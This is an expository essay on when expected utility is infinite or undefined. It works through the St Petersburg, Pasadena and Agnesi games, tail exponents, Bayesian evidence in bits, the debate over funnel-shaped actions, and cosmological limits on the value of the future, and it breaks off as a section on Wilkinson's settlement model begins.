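# Extreme outcomes and undefined expected utility: how much probability and how much evidence it takes

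## Expected utility and the ways it can fail to exist

Expected utility theory is decision theory's standard account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. It assigns each available action a number, its expected utility, and recommends an action with the highest number. The theory works when an action has finitely many possible outcomes, each of finite value. When an action has infinitely many possible outcomes, and they get better or worse without limit, its expected utility can be infinite or undefined. Nicolaus Bernoulli described an infinite case in 1713, and Siméon Poisson found a probability distribution with no expectation in 1824.

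A utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is, either for the person choosing or by some wider standard, such as the total welfare of everyone affected. Its zero point and unit are conventions, as they are for temperature. Utilities determine how outcomes trade off against chances, so an even chance of gaining 10 units is as good as a sure gain of 5.

To compute an action's expected utility, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the products. The philosophers Hájek and Jackson give a simple example in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*. A bettor receives 10 if a fair coin lands heads and pays 1 if it lands tails, and values each unit of money equally. Accepting the bet has an expected utility of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5. Declining has an expected utility of 0, so under expected utility theory the bettor should accept.

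### The four cases

The sum for the coin bet has a good part, 5, from the outcomes above zero, and a bad part, 0.5, from the outcomes below zero. Any expectation can be split this way. All the terms within one part have the same sign, so the order of adding them doesn't matter, and the part either adds up to a finite total or grows without limit. *Probability and Stochastic Processes I*, a set of university lecture notes, defines the expectation as the good part minus the bad part, provided that at least one of them is finite. There are four cases, depending on which parts are finite.

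| Good part | Bad part | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| finite | finite | a finite number |
| infinite | finite | plus infinity |
| finite | infinite | minus infinity |
| infinite | infinite | undefined |

The last row has no value because infinity minus infinity is undefined. In (1 + 1 + 1 + …) − (1 + 1 + 1 + …), the result depends on how we pair the terms, and there is no reason to prefer one pairing over another. If each 1 in the first series cancels the 1 in the same place in the second, nothing is left over. If the cancelling starts with the second 1 in the first series, 1 is left over, and if it starts with the 101st, 100 is left over.

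Moving the zero point of the utility scale does not move an action from one row to another. Adding a constant to every utility changes each part by at most the size of that constant, which cannot make an infinite part finite or a finite part infinite. Whether an expectation is undefined therefore does not depend on where someone draws the line between good and bad.

### Three games

In the St Petersburg game, someone flips a fair coin until it first comes up heads. If that happens on flip n, the player wins 2^n units. This has probability 1/2^n, so each possible outcome adds 2^n × 1/2^n = 1 to the expected utility, and the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … is plus infinity. Still, nearly all wins are small. The player wins no more than 4 units with probability 3/4, and 1,024 or more with probability 1/512. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) remarks that few people would pay more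 than 20 dollars to play for dollars, although a person who valued every dollar equally and maximized expected utility would pay any price.

The early answer was that people do not value every dollar equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces it to a letter that Gabriel Cramér wrote in 1728. Cramér calculated that if the value of money rises with its square root, a version of the game with prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is worth about 2.9 coins. This solves the problem for money prizes, but not for the version decision theorists now discuss, in which prizes are stated in utility and each is made large enough to be worth 2^n units to the player.

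The expected utility is infinite only because of the far end of the list. Suppose the bank can pay at most 2^40 units, about 1.1 trillion. The first 40 outcomes contribute 1 each, and all later outcomes together contribute 2^40 × 1/2^40 = 1, so the expected utility is 41. A bank a thousand times richer would add only about 10. In the uncapped game, whoever pays the prizes has an expected utility of minus infinity, because the sum is the same with its sign reversed.

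In *Vexing expectations*, Harris Nover and Alan Hájek (2004) altered the payoffs to create a worse problem, the Pasadena game, which uses the same coin. If the first heads comes on flip n, the player wins 2^n/n units when n is odd and loses 2^n/n units when n is even.

| First heads on flip | Probability | Payoff | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
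| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32/5 | 1/5 |

The total depends on the order in which the contributions are added, so one total can't simply be taken as the value of the game. Adding them in the order of the flips gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …, which converges to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. Repeatedly adding one gain and then two losses gives 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which converges to half that, about 0.347, even though every term still appears exactly once.

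Reordering the terms can produce any other total too, a result that goes back to Bernhard Riemann. *A Puzzle About Sums* describes how. To reach 2, add gains until the running total passes 2. This takes the first eight gains, from 1 to 1/15, and brings the total to about 2.02. Subtract the first loss, 1/2, and the total falls to 1.52. Add more gains until it passes 2 again, which takes the next thirteen, down to 1/41. Then subtract the next loss, 1/4, and continue in the same way. The remaining gains can always bring the total back above 2, because 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + … grows without limit, and the remaining losses can always bring it back below 2, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + … also grows without limit. Each time the total crosses 2, it overshoots by no more than the size of the last term used. Since the terms shrink toward zero, the total converges to 2. The same procedure can reach −1,000, and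 a variant makes the total grow toward plus or minus infinity.

Nover and Hájek use a story to argue against treating the order of the flips as the right order for adding the contributions. Someone writes the payoffs on cards, one for each possible outcome, then drops the cards and picks them up in a different order. The game has not changed, because the cards still specify the same prize for every outcome. Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, find this convincing, and accept an expectation for such a game only if the absolute values of the contributions have a finite sum. Of the four cases, only the one in the first row meets this condition. In the Pasadena game the absolute values add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which is infinite.

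The third example uses a single random kick, with no coin flips or sequence. Someone stands one metre from a straight wall that runs forever in both directions and kicks a ball toward it at a random angle, with every angle equally likely. The ball hits the wall v metres to the right of the nearest point, with v negative if it hits to the left. This v follows the Cauchy distribution, whose density is 1/(π(1 + v²)). Chen and Wang mention the curve's older name, the "witch of Agnesi", after a book that Maria Gaetana Agnesi published in 1748, and philosophers call a gamble that yields v units of utility the Agnesi game. Half of all kicks land within a metre of the nearest point, and about one in 1,570 lands more than a kilometre away.

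The curve is symmetric about zero, but its good and bad parts are both infinite, so the expectation is undefined, as in the bottom row. Counting only payoffs between 0 and M, the good part is ln(1 + M²)/(2π), which is about 2.2 when M is a thousand and 4.4 when M is a million. It grows by another 2.2 each time M is multiplied by a thousand, and the bad part grows in the same way. Cutting off both sides at the same distance gives zero, but cutting off the losses at M and the gains at 2M, and then letting M grow, gives about 0.22. Repetition does not help, because the average of a million kicks is exactly as widely scattered as a single kick.

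### Finite outcomes and infinite ones

Blaise Pascal's wager, the argument that one should bet on God's existence because the reward would be infinite, also has an infinite expectation, but for a different reason. In Hájek and Jackson's formulation, salvation has infinite utility, and any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinite. The infinite expectation comes from this single outcome, and without it the wager would be an ordinary calculation.

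No outcome of the three games has infinite utility. Every play that ends in heads yields a finite prize, and every kick that reaches the wall lands at a finite distance. Removing any one prize, or the first billion, leaves the St Petersburg expectation infinite, since each remaining term still adds 1. The value of a chance at a prize also falls in proportion to its probability, so a 1/2^100 chance of winning 2^100 units is worth exactly 1 unit. Hájek and Jackson point out that infinite salvation allows no such exchange, because any nonzero chance of it beats a dollar and a zero chance does not. A critic who rejects infinite rewards as meaningless, as many critics of Pascal do, therefore still has to deal with the Pasadena game. The games do require utilities to have no upper limit or no lower limit, an assumption some decision theorists reject.

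### What an undefined expectation does to choice

An action with an expected utility of plus infinity still has a place in the ranking, above every action whose expected utility is finite. The ranking is coarse, since it puts the St Petersburg game level with a version that always pays 1 unit more. An action whose expected utility is undefined has no place in the ranking. In a choice between the Pasadena game and a certain loss of a million units, expected utility theory recommends the option with the higher expected utility, but the Pasadena game doesn't have one. The theory therefore cannot recommend either option or call them equally good. Wilkinson (2026) concludes in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that, judged by expected utility alone, the Pasadena game is not better than, worse than or equal to any option, including itself.

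This is different from a tie, which a small bonus to either option would break. Nover and Hájek also describe the Altadena game, which is the Pasadena game with 1 unit added to every payoff. However the coin lands, Altadena pays 1 unit more than Pasadena, but its expectation is also undefined, so expected utility theory does not rank it higher. Several philosophers have proposed additional rules that do.

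Nover and Hájek say the problem is that the theory gives no answer where people want one. *Putting Expectations in Order*, a reply to their paper, instead describes the problem as too many conflicting answers, one for each order of adding. Which description fits depends on how expected utility is defined. Under the definition that sums the good and bad parts separately, the order doesn't matter, so there are no conflicting answers and Nover and Hájek's description fits better.

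The problem also affects people who are not sure that they are playing such a game. Suppose an action leads to some ordinary result with probability 0.999999 and to a Pasadena game with probability 0.000001. A millionth of infinity is still infinity, so the good and bad parts of the action's expectation are both infinite, and the expectation as a whole is undefined. The same holds for any smaller probability above zero, so a great deal depends on how people should arrive at their probabilities.

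### Evidence in odds and bits

The usual answer is Bayes' rule, and its simplest form uses odds. A probability of 1/1,000 corresponds to odds of 1 to 999. The prior odds are the odds of one hypothesis against another before a piece of evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that the evidence would have if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule in odds form is then a single multiplication:

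posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood of the first hypothesis ÷ likelihood of the second).

Suppose a bag holds 999 fair coins and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random and starts flipping it. The prior odds that it is the two-headed coin are 1 to 999. A flip lands heads with probability 1 if the coin is two-headed and 1/2 if it is fair, so each head doubles the odds. Evidence that doubles the odds is called one bit. After ten heads in a row, or ten bits of evidence, the odds are 1,024 to 999, slightly better than even. After twenty, they are more than 1,000 to 1.

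Measuring evidence in bits keeps the numbers small even for very improbable hypotheses, because bits grow only with the logarithm of the odds. A hypothesis with prior odds of one to a trillion needs about 40 bits of evidence to reach even odds, or 40 heads in a row in a case like this one.

A two-headed coin cannot land tails, so a single tails has a likelihood of 0 if the coin is two-headed, and the odds of the two-headed coin drop to 0. No finite number of bits can do this, since halving a positive number repeatedly never yields 0. Likewise, a person who began with a probability of 0 for the two-headed coin would still have 0 after a million heads, because 0 times any finite factor is 0. Moving a probability down to zero, or up from it, would take infinitely many bits of evidence. Real observations arguably never supply that many. If an observer has one chance in a million of misreading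 heads as tails, a report of tails is strong but finite evidence against the two-headed coin, worth about 19 bits.

Hájek described a version of the Pasadena game as a thought experiment about "a physically impossible game". But Wilkinson argues that the total value of humanity's future plausibly has the same kind of distribution, which would give every action available to anyone an undefined expectation. Two questions bear on whether real choices are like this. The first is how probable extreme outcomes must be, and how slowly their probability must fall as they become more extreme, for the positive and negative parts of the expectation both to be infinite. The second is how much evidence a reasonable person would need to believe that the world is like this, and whether any finite number of bits would be enough.

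## How much probability must fall on extreme outcomes

No fixed amount of probability makes an expectation infinite or undefined. Whether it is depends on how fast probability falls as outcomes become more extreme. For example, in each of two games, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes n flips, the first game gives 1.9^n units of utility and the second gives 2^n. The probability of taking n flips is 1/2^n in both games, so the expected utility of the first is 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …, which adds up to 19. The second is the St Petersburg game, and its expected utility is infinite.

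A high probability of an enormous outcome can still leave expected utility finite. For example, a 50% chance of 10^100 units of utility, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 5 × 10^99.

### A test for each tail

The tail of a distribution is the part beyond some chosen extreme value. Tail probabilities alone determine whether an expectation is finite. Write U for the utility of an action's outcome and |U| for its size, ignoring the sign. The expectation of |U| is finite exactly when this sum is finite:

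P(|U| ≥ 1) + P(|U| ≥ 2) + P(|U| ≥ 3) + …

An outcome of size 3.7 is at least 1, at least 2 and at least 3, but not at least 4, so its probability appears in three terms of the sum. Every outcome's probability appears once for each whole unit of its size. The sum is therefore the expectation of |U| with each outcome's size rounded down to a whole number. Rounding down takes less than 1 off each size, so the true expectation is at least as large as the sum and at most 1 larger. *Properties of moments of random variables* (Dufour, 1995) gives these two bounds. If either the sum or the expectation is infinite, so is the other.

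In the St Petersburg game the prizes are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The chances of winning at least 1 unit and at least 2 are both 1. The chances of winning at least 3 and at least 4 are both 1/2, so together they add 1 to the sum. The four terms from 5 to 8 are 1/4 each and add another 1, as do the eight terms from 9 to 16. This pattern continues, so the sum grows without limit.

Since no term is larger than 1, deleting the first billion terms lowers the sum by at most a billion, which can't make an infinite sum finite. Outcomes smaller than a billion units therefore don't affect whether the sum is finite or infinite, and the same holds for any other fixed size.

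An infinite expectation of |U| could come from the gains, the losses or both. We can find out which by applying the test to each tail separately, summing P(U ≥ n) over n for the gains and P(U ≤ −n) for the losses. The expected utility is undefined only when both sums are infinite.

Dufour also gives a quicker check, which can rule out a finite expectation but cannot establish one. If the expectation is finite, the contribution from outcomes of u or more must shrink to zero as u grows. That contribution is at least u × P(U ≥ u), so this product must shrink to zero too. The St Petersburg game fails the check because the product is 2 at every prize. The Agnesi game, where the payoff is the point at which a randomly aimed ball hits an endless wall, also fails, because the product approaches 1/π, or about 0.32.

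The Pasadena game passes this check, but its expectation is still undefined. The product is 4/(3n) for a prize won on flip n, so it shrinks to zero, but too slowly. The gains contribute 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …, which adds up to infinity, and the losses also contribute an infinite total.

### The tail exponent

Power laws are the simplest tails to calculate with. Suppose U is always at least 1, and the probability that it exceeds u is 1/u^a. Here a is the tail exponent, and a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. Outcomes above 10u are a hundred times less likely than outcomes above u when a is 2, ten times less likely when a is 1, and about three times less likely when a is 1/2.

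For a quantity that is never negative, the mean equals the area under the curve P(U > u), which is the continuous version of the sum in the test. Between 0 and 1 the curve has height 1, so the area there is 1. Beyond 1 the area is 1/(a − 1), provided a is greater than 1. The mean is therefore 1 + 1/(a − 1) = a/(a − 1), which is 2 when a is 2, 11 when a is 1.1, and 101 when a is 1.01. When a is 1, the area between 1 and M is the natural logarithm of M, which grows without limit as M does, so the mean is infinite. It is also infinite for every smaller a.

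These means can depend on very improbable outcomes even when they are finite. At an exponent of 1.01, the mean is 101, and half of it comes from outcomes above 2^100, or about 10^30. Those outcomes have a combined probability of about 4 in 10^31.

Simple calculations can produce an exponent of 1. Chen and Wang's example is 1 divided by a random number between 0 and 1. The result exceeds u exactly when the random number is below 1/u, which has probability 1/u. They also mention 1 divided by a draw from a bell curve centred on zero. That draw can fall just above or just below zero, so both tails of the result have an exponent of 1 and its expectation is undefined.

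Tails need not follow an exact power law. Chen and Wang's definition allows an additional factor that changes very slowly, such as a logarithm. This factor can affect whether the mean is finite only when the exponent is exactly 1. For example, suppose U is always at least e, the base of natural logarithms (about 2.718). The mean is infinite if the probability that U exceeds u is e/(u ln u), but it is 2e, about 5.4, if that probability is e/(u (ln u)²).

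Analysts estimate tail exponents from the largest observations in a data set, often the top 1 to 5 percent. In the Hill method, they divide each of these observations by the smallest of them, average the natural logarithms of the results, and divide 1 by that average. Chen and Wang report an exponent of about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in the Canadian province of Alberta, and between 0.6 and 0.7 for losses from cyber attacks. These estimates describe losses of the sizes recorded so far, and applying the same exponent to losses a trillion times larger requires a further assumption.

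### What a ceiling does

A loss of money cannot exceed all the money in the world, so its true mean is finite. A gain in utility also has a finite mean if utility has a maximum. If that maximum is M, any outcome that would otherwise be worth more counts as M, and the area under the curve stops at M. The mean is then 1 + ln M for an exponent of 1 and 2√M − 1 for an exponent of 1/2. The table uses a maximum of 10^100 units.

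| Tail exponent | Chance of exceeding a million units | Mean without a ceiling | Mean with a ceiling of 10^100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in a trillion | 2 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 0.25 in a million | 11 | 11 |
| 1.01 | 0.87 in a million | 101 | 91 |
| 1 | 1 in a million | infinite | 231 |
| 0.99 | 1.15 in a million | infinite | 901 |
| 1/2 | 1 in a thousand | infinite | 2 × 10^50 |

Without a ceiling, the mean jumps from 101 to infinity as the exponent falls from 1.01 to 1, although the chance of exceeding a million units barely changes. A ceiling removes the jump, and the mean rises steadily from 91 to 231 to 901 as the exponent falls.

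Gabriel Cramér also proposed a ceiling on utility in the St Petersburg game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that twenty million coins are worth no more to a sensible person than ten million, because ten million would satisfy every reasonable desire. The ceiling has the same effect as a limit on the bank's funds. Doubling it adds only 1 unit to the game's expected utility, so a rough estimate of the ceiling is enough for this game.

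The position of the ceiling matters far more when the tails are heavier. At an exponent of 1/2, raising the ceiling a hundredfold makes the mean about ten times larger. With the ceiling at 10^100, the mean is finite, but about 95 percent of it comes from outcomes above 10^98, which have a combined probability of 10^−49. In the literature on the undefined expectation of humanity's future, Wilkinson uses the Aquila game, whose tails both have an exponent of 1/2, as a simplified model of the value of the far future.

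If both tails are heavy, a finite expected utility requires both a ceiling on gains and a floor on losses, because with a ceiling alone the losses make it minus infinity. Its value then depends on where both limits are set. For example, a gamble that is equally likely to yield a gain or a loss, with a tail exponent of 1/2 on both sides, has an expected utility of 0 if the ceiling is 10^100 and the floor is −10^100. Moving the floor to −10^102 changes the expected utility to −9 × 10^50.

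This helps explain why statisticians use distributions with infinite means for losses they know are limited. Chen and Wang say these distributions often fit the data better, and warn that capping them can give varying or misleading results. If nobody knows the maximum loss to within a factor of a hundred, a mean that depends on it is not very informative.

### Mixing in a small chance of a game

Even a very small probability p of a Pasadena game makes an action's expectation undefined, however ordinary its other results are. The tail test proves this. The action's utility U is at least n whenever the game takes place and pays at least n, so P(U ≥ n) is at least p times the probability that the game pays n or more. Summed over all n, the action's probabilities therefore total at least p times the game's total. The game's total is infinite, so p times it is also infinite, even if p is 10^−100.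 The same argument applies to the losses, so both tails fail the test. The ordinary results can't make either sum finite, because they can only add nonnegative probabilities to it.

Any nonzero chance of playing a St Petersburg game makes an action's expected gains infinite, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the St Petersburg paradox "contagious". If the expected losses are finite, the action's expected utility is plus infinity. But if there is also a 10^−200 chance that the person will have to pay out the prizes in such a game, the expected losses are infinite too, and the expected utility is undefined.

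When p is small, its effect on expected utility comes from extremely large outcomes. If the chance p of playing the St Petersburg game is 10^−100, each possible length of the game adds 10^−100 to the action's expected utility. Adding a single unit takes 10^100 such contributions, the last from a prize of 2^(10^100). If prizes are capped at 10^100 units, the chance of playing is worth only about 3 × 10^−98, which is small enough to ignore safely. The same chance of playing a game with a tail exponent of 1/2 is worth a full unit once the cap reaches about 2.5 × 10^199, which is far lower than the St Petersburg game requires.

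Adding an ordinary payoff to the game's payoff doesn't make the expectation defined either, provided the ordinary payoff has a finite expected size. The game's gains can never exceed the combined gains plus the size of the ordinary payoff, so if the combined gains had a finite expectation, the game's gains would have one too, and they do not. The same argument applies to the losses. The combined expectation can be defined if the other payoff has heavy tails of its own and offsets the game, as when one person holds both sides of the same bet. Wilkinson applies this reasoning to the future, and assumes that value created before some distant date does not offset value created after it in this way.

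### Three meanings of "non-negligible"

The claim that extreme outcomes matter only if they have a non-negligible probability could refer to the probability of a single outcome, of a whole tail of the distribution, or of a hypothesis about how outcomes arise.

A single outcome of finite utility cannot make an expectation infinite or undefined, whatever its probability, because it contributes its utility times its probability, which is finite. The same is true of any finite collection of such outcomes. Evidence that a particular disaster has a probability of 1/1,000 may show that it deserves a great deal of attention, but it does not show that any expectation is undefined.

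The probability of exceeding a given point does not determine whether the mean is finite either. The power law with an exponent of 1 has one chance in a million of exceeding a million units, and its mean is infinite. A gamble that pays 1,000,001 units with probability one in a million, and 1 unit otherwise, has the same chance of exceeding a million, but its mean is about 2. The mean can be finite even when there is some probability beyond every point. This is true of the power law with an exponent of 2, whose mean is also 2.

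A chance hypothesis says that some process produces outcomes with stated objective probabilities, for example that a Pasadena game will take place. Any positive probability that this game will take place is enough to make expected utility undefined, as the mixing argument shows. Wilkinson points out that giving this kind of hypothesis a positive probability is a bigger commitment than giving one to each possible outcome. A person could think it overconfident to rule out any particular level of value and still rule out that a Pasadena game will ever take place.

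Ruling out every game with an infinite expectation would not guarantee that the overall expectation is finite. Suppose someone considers an endless list of hypotheses, gives the k-th one a probability of 1/2^k, and is certain that the outcome will be worth 2^k units if that hypothesis is true. Each hypothesis has a finite expectation, but together they give the same distribution as the St Petersburg game, so the overall expectation is infinite. Heavy tails can therefore come from uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, even if no process in the world is heavy-tailed.

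### The dispute over funnel-shaped actions

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that everyday actions have undefined expected utility. He imagines a chart that shows every possible outcome of an action as a point, with less probable outcomes further to the right and better outcomes higher up. His example is a $7,000 donation to a charity that distributes malaria nets. At the left of the chart, the donation saves roughly one life. Further right, it saves someone who goes on to cure cancer, or the shipment starts a world war. Much further right, the nets save a visitor from another dimension, who then rescues or kills an astronomical number of people.

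Kokotajlo thinks that the stakes eventually rise faster than the probabilities fall. The points would then spread out above and below the centre line in a profile he calls "funnel-shaped". As someone considers less and less likely outcomes, the running total of expected utility swings between huge positive and huge negative values. Ignoring outcomes below some minimum probability gives a definite answer, but one that depends mostly on the outcomes near the cutoff. The power law with an exponent of 1/2 also depends on the cutoff in this way. Its expected value is about 10,000 units if we ignore the most extreme 1/10,000 of the distribution, and about a million if we ignore only the most extreme millionth.

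In the comments, Kokotajlo wrote that most new outcomes would change the total very little, but that there would always be another that dwarfed everything considered before it and might reverse the total's sign. A reader objected that these rare outcomes are so improbable that they may matter less than the ordinary effects of a donation. The reader added that nobody had estimated the probabilities of the remote effects to see what shape they form. Kokotajlo replied that the problem disappears if the profiles are not funnel-shaped, but maintained that they are for many utility functions in use, such as those in which every extra year of healthy life adds the same amount.

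Under the tail test, this disagreement is about how fast the outcomes grow compared with how fast their probabilities fall. Suppose outcomes grow by a factor of c each time their probability halves, with gains and losses alternating. If c is 1.9, the contributions shrink by 5 percent at each step and the expectation is finite, so the objection is right. If c is 3, the running total goes 1.5, −0.75, 2.63, −2.44, 5.16 and keeps swinging more widely, as Kokotajlo describes. The boundary is at c = 2, which corresponds to a tail exponent of 1. Knowing that the remote outcomes are improbable and enormous is not enough to determine which side of this boundary an action is on.

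Kokotajlo's picture is also more dramatic than necessary, because an expectation can be undefined even if no remote outcome contributes far more than the earlier ones. In the Pasadena game, the contributions get steadily smaller, and adding them in the order of the flips gives a running total that settles near 0.693.

One reader also suggested that most bizarre possibilities are neither very good nor very bad, so the outcomes at each level of improbability form a bell curve around the middle. Kokotajlo answered that this would not change the result, and a calculation supports him. Suppose the k-th level has probability 1/2^k and its outcomes form a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation 2^k. Each level has an expected utility of zero, but it adds about 0.4 to the good part of the total and 0.4 to the bad part, so both parts are infinite and the expectation is undefined. If the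 standard deviation were 1.9^k instead, each part would total about 7.6 and the expectation would be zero.

The same reader thought that the remote effects of a generally good action would lean toward the good. A constant lean doesn't change the result of the test. If gains are 99 times as likely as losses of the same size, and the gains have an infinite sum, the losses have 1/99 of that sum, also infinite. To avoid an undefined expectation, the probability of losses would have to fall faster than the probability of gains, and fast enough for the losses to have a finite sum. The expected utility would then be plus infinity. Similarly, Wilkinson finds that the expectation of the Aquila game remains undefined when he skews the game toward good or bad outcomes.

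An undefined expectation requires much more than infinitely many possible outcomes. If a game pays n units when the first heads comes on flip n, there are infinitely many outcomes and no highest prize, but the expected utility is only 2. Even when the expectation is finite, estimates of it can fluctuate wildly. For example, the power law with an exponent of 1.01 has a mean of 101, but the average of a million draws usually comes out around 15, because the outcomes that account for most of the mean are too rare to appear.

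To establish his claim, Kokotajlo must show that, for both good and bad outcomes, the stakes at least roughly double each time the probability halves, and that this continues indefinitely. He argues that this follows from common ways of assigning probabilities to hypotheses, together with the view that saving twice as many lives is always twice as good. To show that the expectation is finite, a critic must show that the stakes grow more slowly than this in both tails.

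## Whether extremely good or bad states of the world can be reached

An expectation is undefined only if both tails continue indefinitely, so a limit on how good and how bad the world can become would remove the problem. Physics may set such a limit, because lives require matter, energy and time, and only a finite amount of matter seems to be within reach in an expanding universe. The limit would apply to both terrible and wonderful futures, since both consist of lives that use resources. But it would cap total value only if a single life cannot be arbitrarily good or bad, which is a question about utility, not physics.

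### Limits on matter, energy and time

Under the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, the expansion of space is speeding up because of dark energy, whose density stays constant as space grows. In this model, distances between galaxy groups will eventually double every 12 billion years. The galaxies are then like marks on a grid that stretches with space. Light keeps the same speed, so in each doubling period it crosses half as much of the grid as in the period before. The grid distances it crosses shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so light can cross only a finite distance on the grid in total.

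Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a signal leaving Earth now can reach only galaxies currently within 16.5 billion light years. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives almost the same figure, 16.6 billion. This region contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. Spacecraft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of it. About three galaxies move out of reach every year, and in about 150 billion years only the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies bound to our own by gravity, will remain within reach. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, doubt that any civilization could change this, because an alteration to dark energy would start in one place and probably spread no faster than light.

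Ord puts the total energy of the reachable region at about 10^70 joules. This also limits computation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one binary digit from a computer's memory takes a minimum amount of energy, which is lower at lower temperatures. A civilization could wait for the universe to cool, but the temperature stops falling after about 1.4 trillion years, at around 10^−30 degrees above absolute zero. The minimum is then about 10^−53 joules per erasure, so 10^70 joules would allow at most about 10^123 erasures. Ord warns that there may be no hardware that works at such temperatures. But Landauer's principle does not limit operations that erase nothing.

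The time available for life may also be limited. Stars will stop forming in roughly ten trillion years, and many physicists suspect that matter eventually decays. In *Riding Gravity Away from Doomsday*, Sen (2015) argues that a bubble of space in a lower-energy state will eventually form somewhere, expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reaches. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman (2000) conclude that eternal life made of matter is implausible in any universe, with or without dark energy.

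*How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021) estimates how many lives these resources could support. In the table, "digital lives" are the lives of minds that run on computers.

| Region settled | Biological lives | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^45 |
| All reachable galaxies | 10^45 | 10^54 |

The Earth row assumes that humanity lasts about a million years. Newberry also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who estimated that the future could contain at least 10^35 human lives, or at least 10^58 with digital minds. Both estimates are cautious. The lower one, for example, allows an average of only a billion lives per century around each star. If each digital life needs at least one erasure, the limit on erasures gives a very generous maximum of 10^123 digital lives.

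### Why a probable ceiling is not enough

If any of these figures were certain to be a maximum, expected utility would be finite. If the maximum is only very probable, larger values remain possible and can still make the expectation infinite. Suppose someone is 99.9999 percent sure that total value cannot exceed 10^58 units, and that without this ceiling the total would follow the power law with a tail exponent of 1/2. With the ceiling, the mean is about 2 × 10^29 units. The remaining one-in-a-million chance that there is no ceiling contributes just as much once we count outcomes up to 10^70. Its contribution grows without limit as we count larger outcomes, so the overall mean is infinite. If losses follow the same pattern, the expectation is undefined.

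The mean can still be infinite even if a person is certain that some ceiling exists, because they may be uncertain about its height. With a tail exponent of 1/2, the mean is roughly twice the square root of the ceiling, so a ceiling a hundred times higher makes the mean about ten times larger. If that higher ceiling is only ten times less likely, and this pattern continues forever, the average over all possible ceilings is infinite. To get a finite mean from physics, a person has to rule out ceilings above some height or give higher ceilings probabilities that fall quickly enough.

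### Reasons to doubt the ceiling

The finite reach of light depends on accelerating expansion, and recent evidence suggests that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, may be changing. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument has measured the distances of millions of galaxies. When its researchers combined their results with observations of supernovas and of radiation from the early universe, they found 3 to 4 sigma evidence that dark energy varies, according to *ΛCDM: The path forward* (2025). If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a signal this strong between once in 370 times and once in 16,000. A catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovas also points to changing dark energy, according to *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026).

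If the trend continues, the acceleration could weaken and eventually stop, as *Does Early Dark Energy Absorb the DESI Late-Time Dynamics Signal?* (2026) points out. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) describes three possible futures. Dark energy could recover its strength, and the expansion would continue to accelerate. It could fade almost to nothing, and matter would then control the expansion, which would slow down but never end. Or its density could become negative, and the universe would collapse in a Big Crunch. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls a Big Crunch a remote possibility.

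If dark energy faded, the number of reachable galaxies would have no limit. When matter controls the expansion, distances between galaxies grow in proportion to time to the power 2/3. The distance light can cross, measured on a grid that expands with space, then grows with the cube root of time, so the number of galaxies within reach grows roughly in proportion to time. A Big Crunch would impose a limit, because it would end both growth and time.

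The observations do not show which future is right. *The path forward* calls the best-fitting model's behaviour surprising, since it implies that we live at a very special time, shortly after dark energy suddenly appeared and then disappeared. The formula behind the fit also has known shortcomings, and extending it far into the future assumes that it will still hold then. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) says that the standard model predicts endless exponential expansion, but that the properties of dark energy and dark matter are not yet known well enough to determine the details.

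Access to unlimited galaxies might not provide unlimited resources. Ord notes that most of the matter may have decayed before anyone arrives, and that other civilizations would eventually claim some of the territory. He thinks slower expansion might still allow a scheme that the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1979, in which a civilization would think more and more slowly as the universe cooled, spreading a finite supply of energy over an infinite number of thoughts. Dyson's scheme seems impossible under ΛCDM, because it requires structures that keep growing, and nothing more than about 17 billion light years away could ever return. Krauss and Starkman doubt that the scheme would work in any universe.

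Even if dark energy does not fade, someone might find a way to extract usable energy from it, and the supply would then grow without limit as space expanded. Future people might also create new universes. Wilkinson cites theoretical work on making them through quantum tunnelling or black holes, including a proposal in which the creators could briefly enter the new universe. Krauss and Starkman also mention new universes as a possible way around the limits they describe. Nobody knows whether any of this can be done, but ruling it out for certain would require a complete theory of gravity, which physicists do not have.

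Some scenarios make the total infinite. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) note in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that on some versions of the standard model, the universe lasts forever and random fluctuations keep producing life. They think our own effects would still be finite, to a good approximation, but they do not rule out physical scenarios in which an action has infinite predictable effects. Infinite outcomes raise a separate problem, as in Pascal's wager.

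### Wilkinson's settlement model

The lack of a ceiling does not by itself make the tail heavy, but Wilkinson describes a model with a heavy tail. He considers the model a stronger argument than the mere possibility that someone will one day play a Pasadena game, which a person might reasonably rule out.

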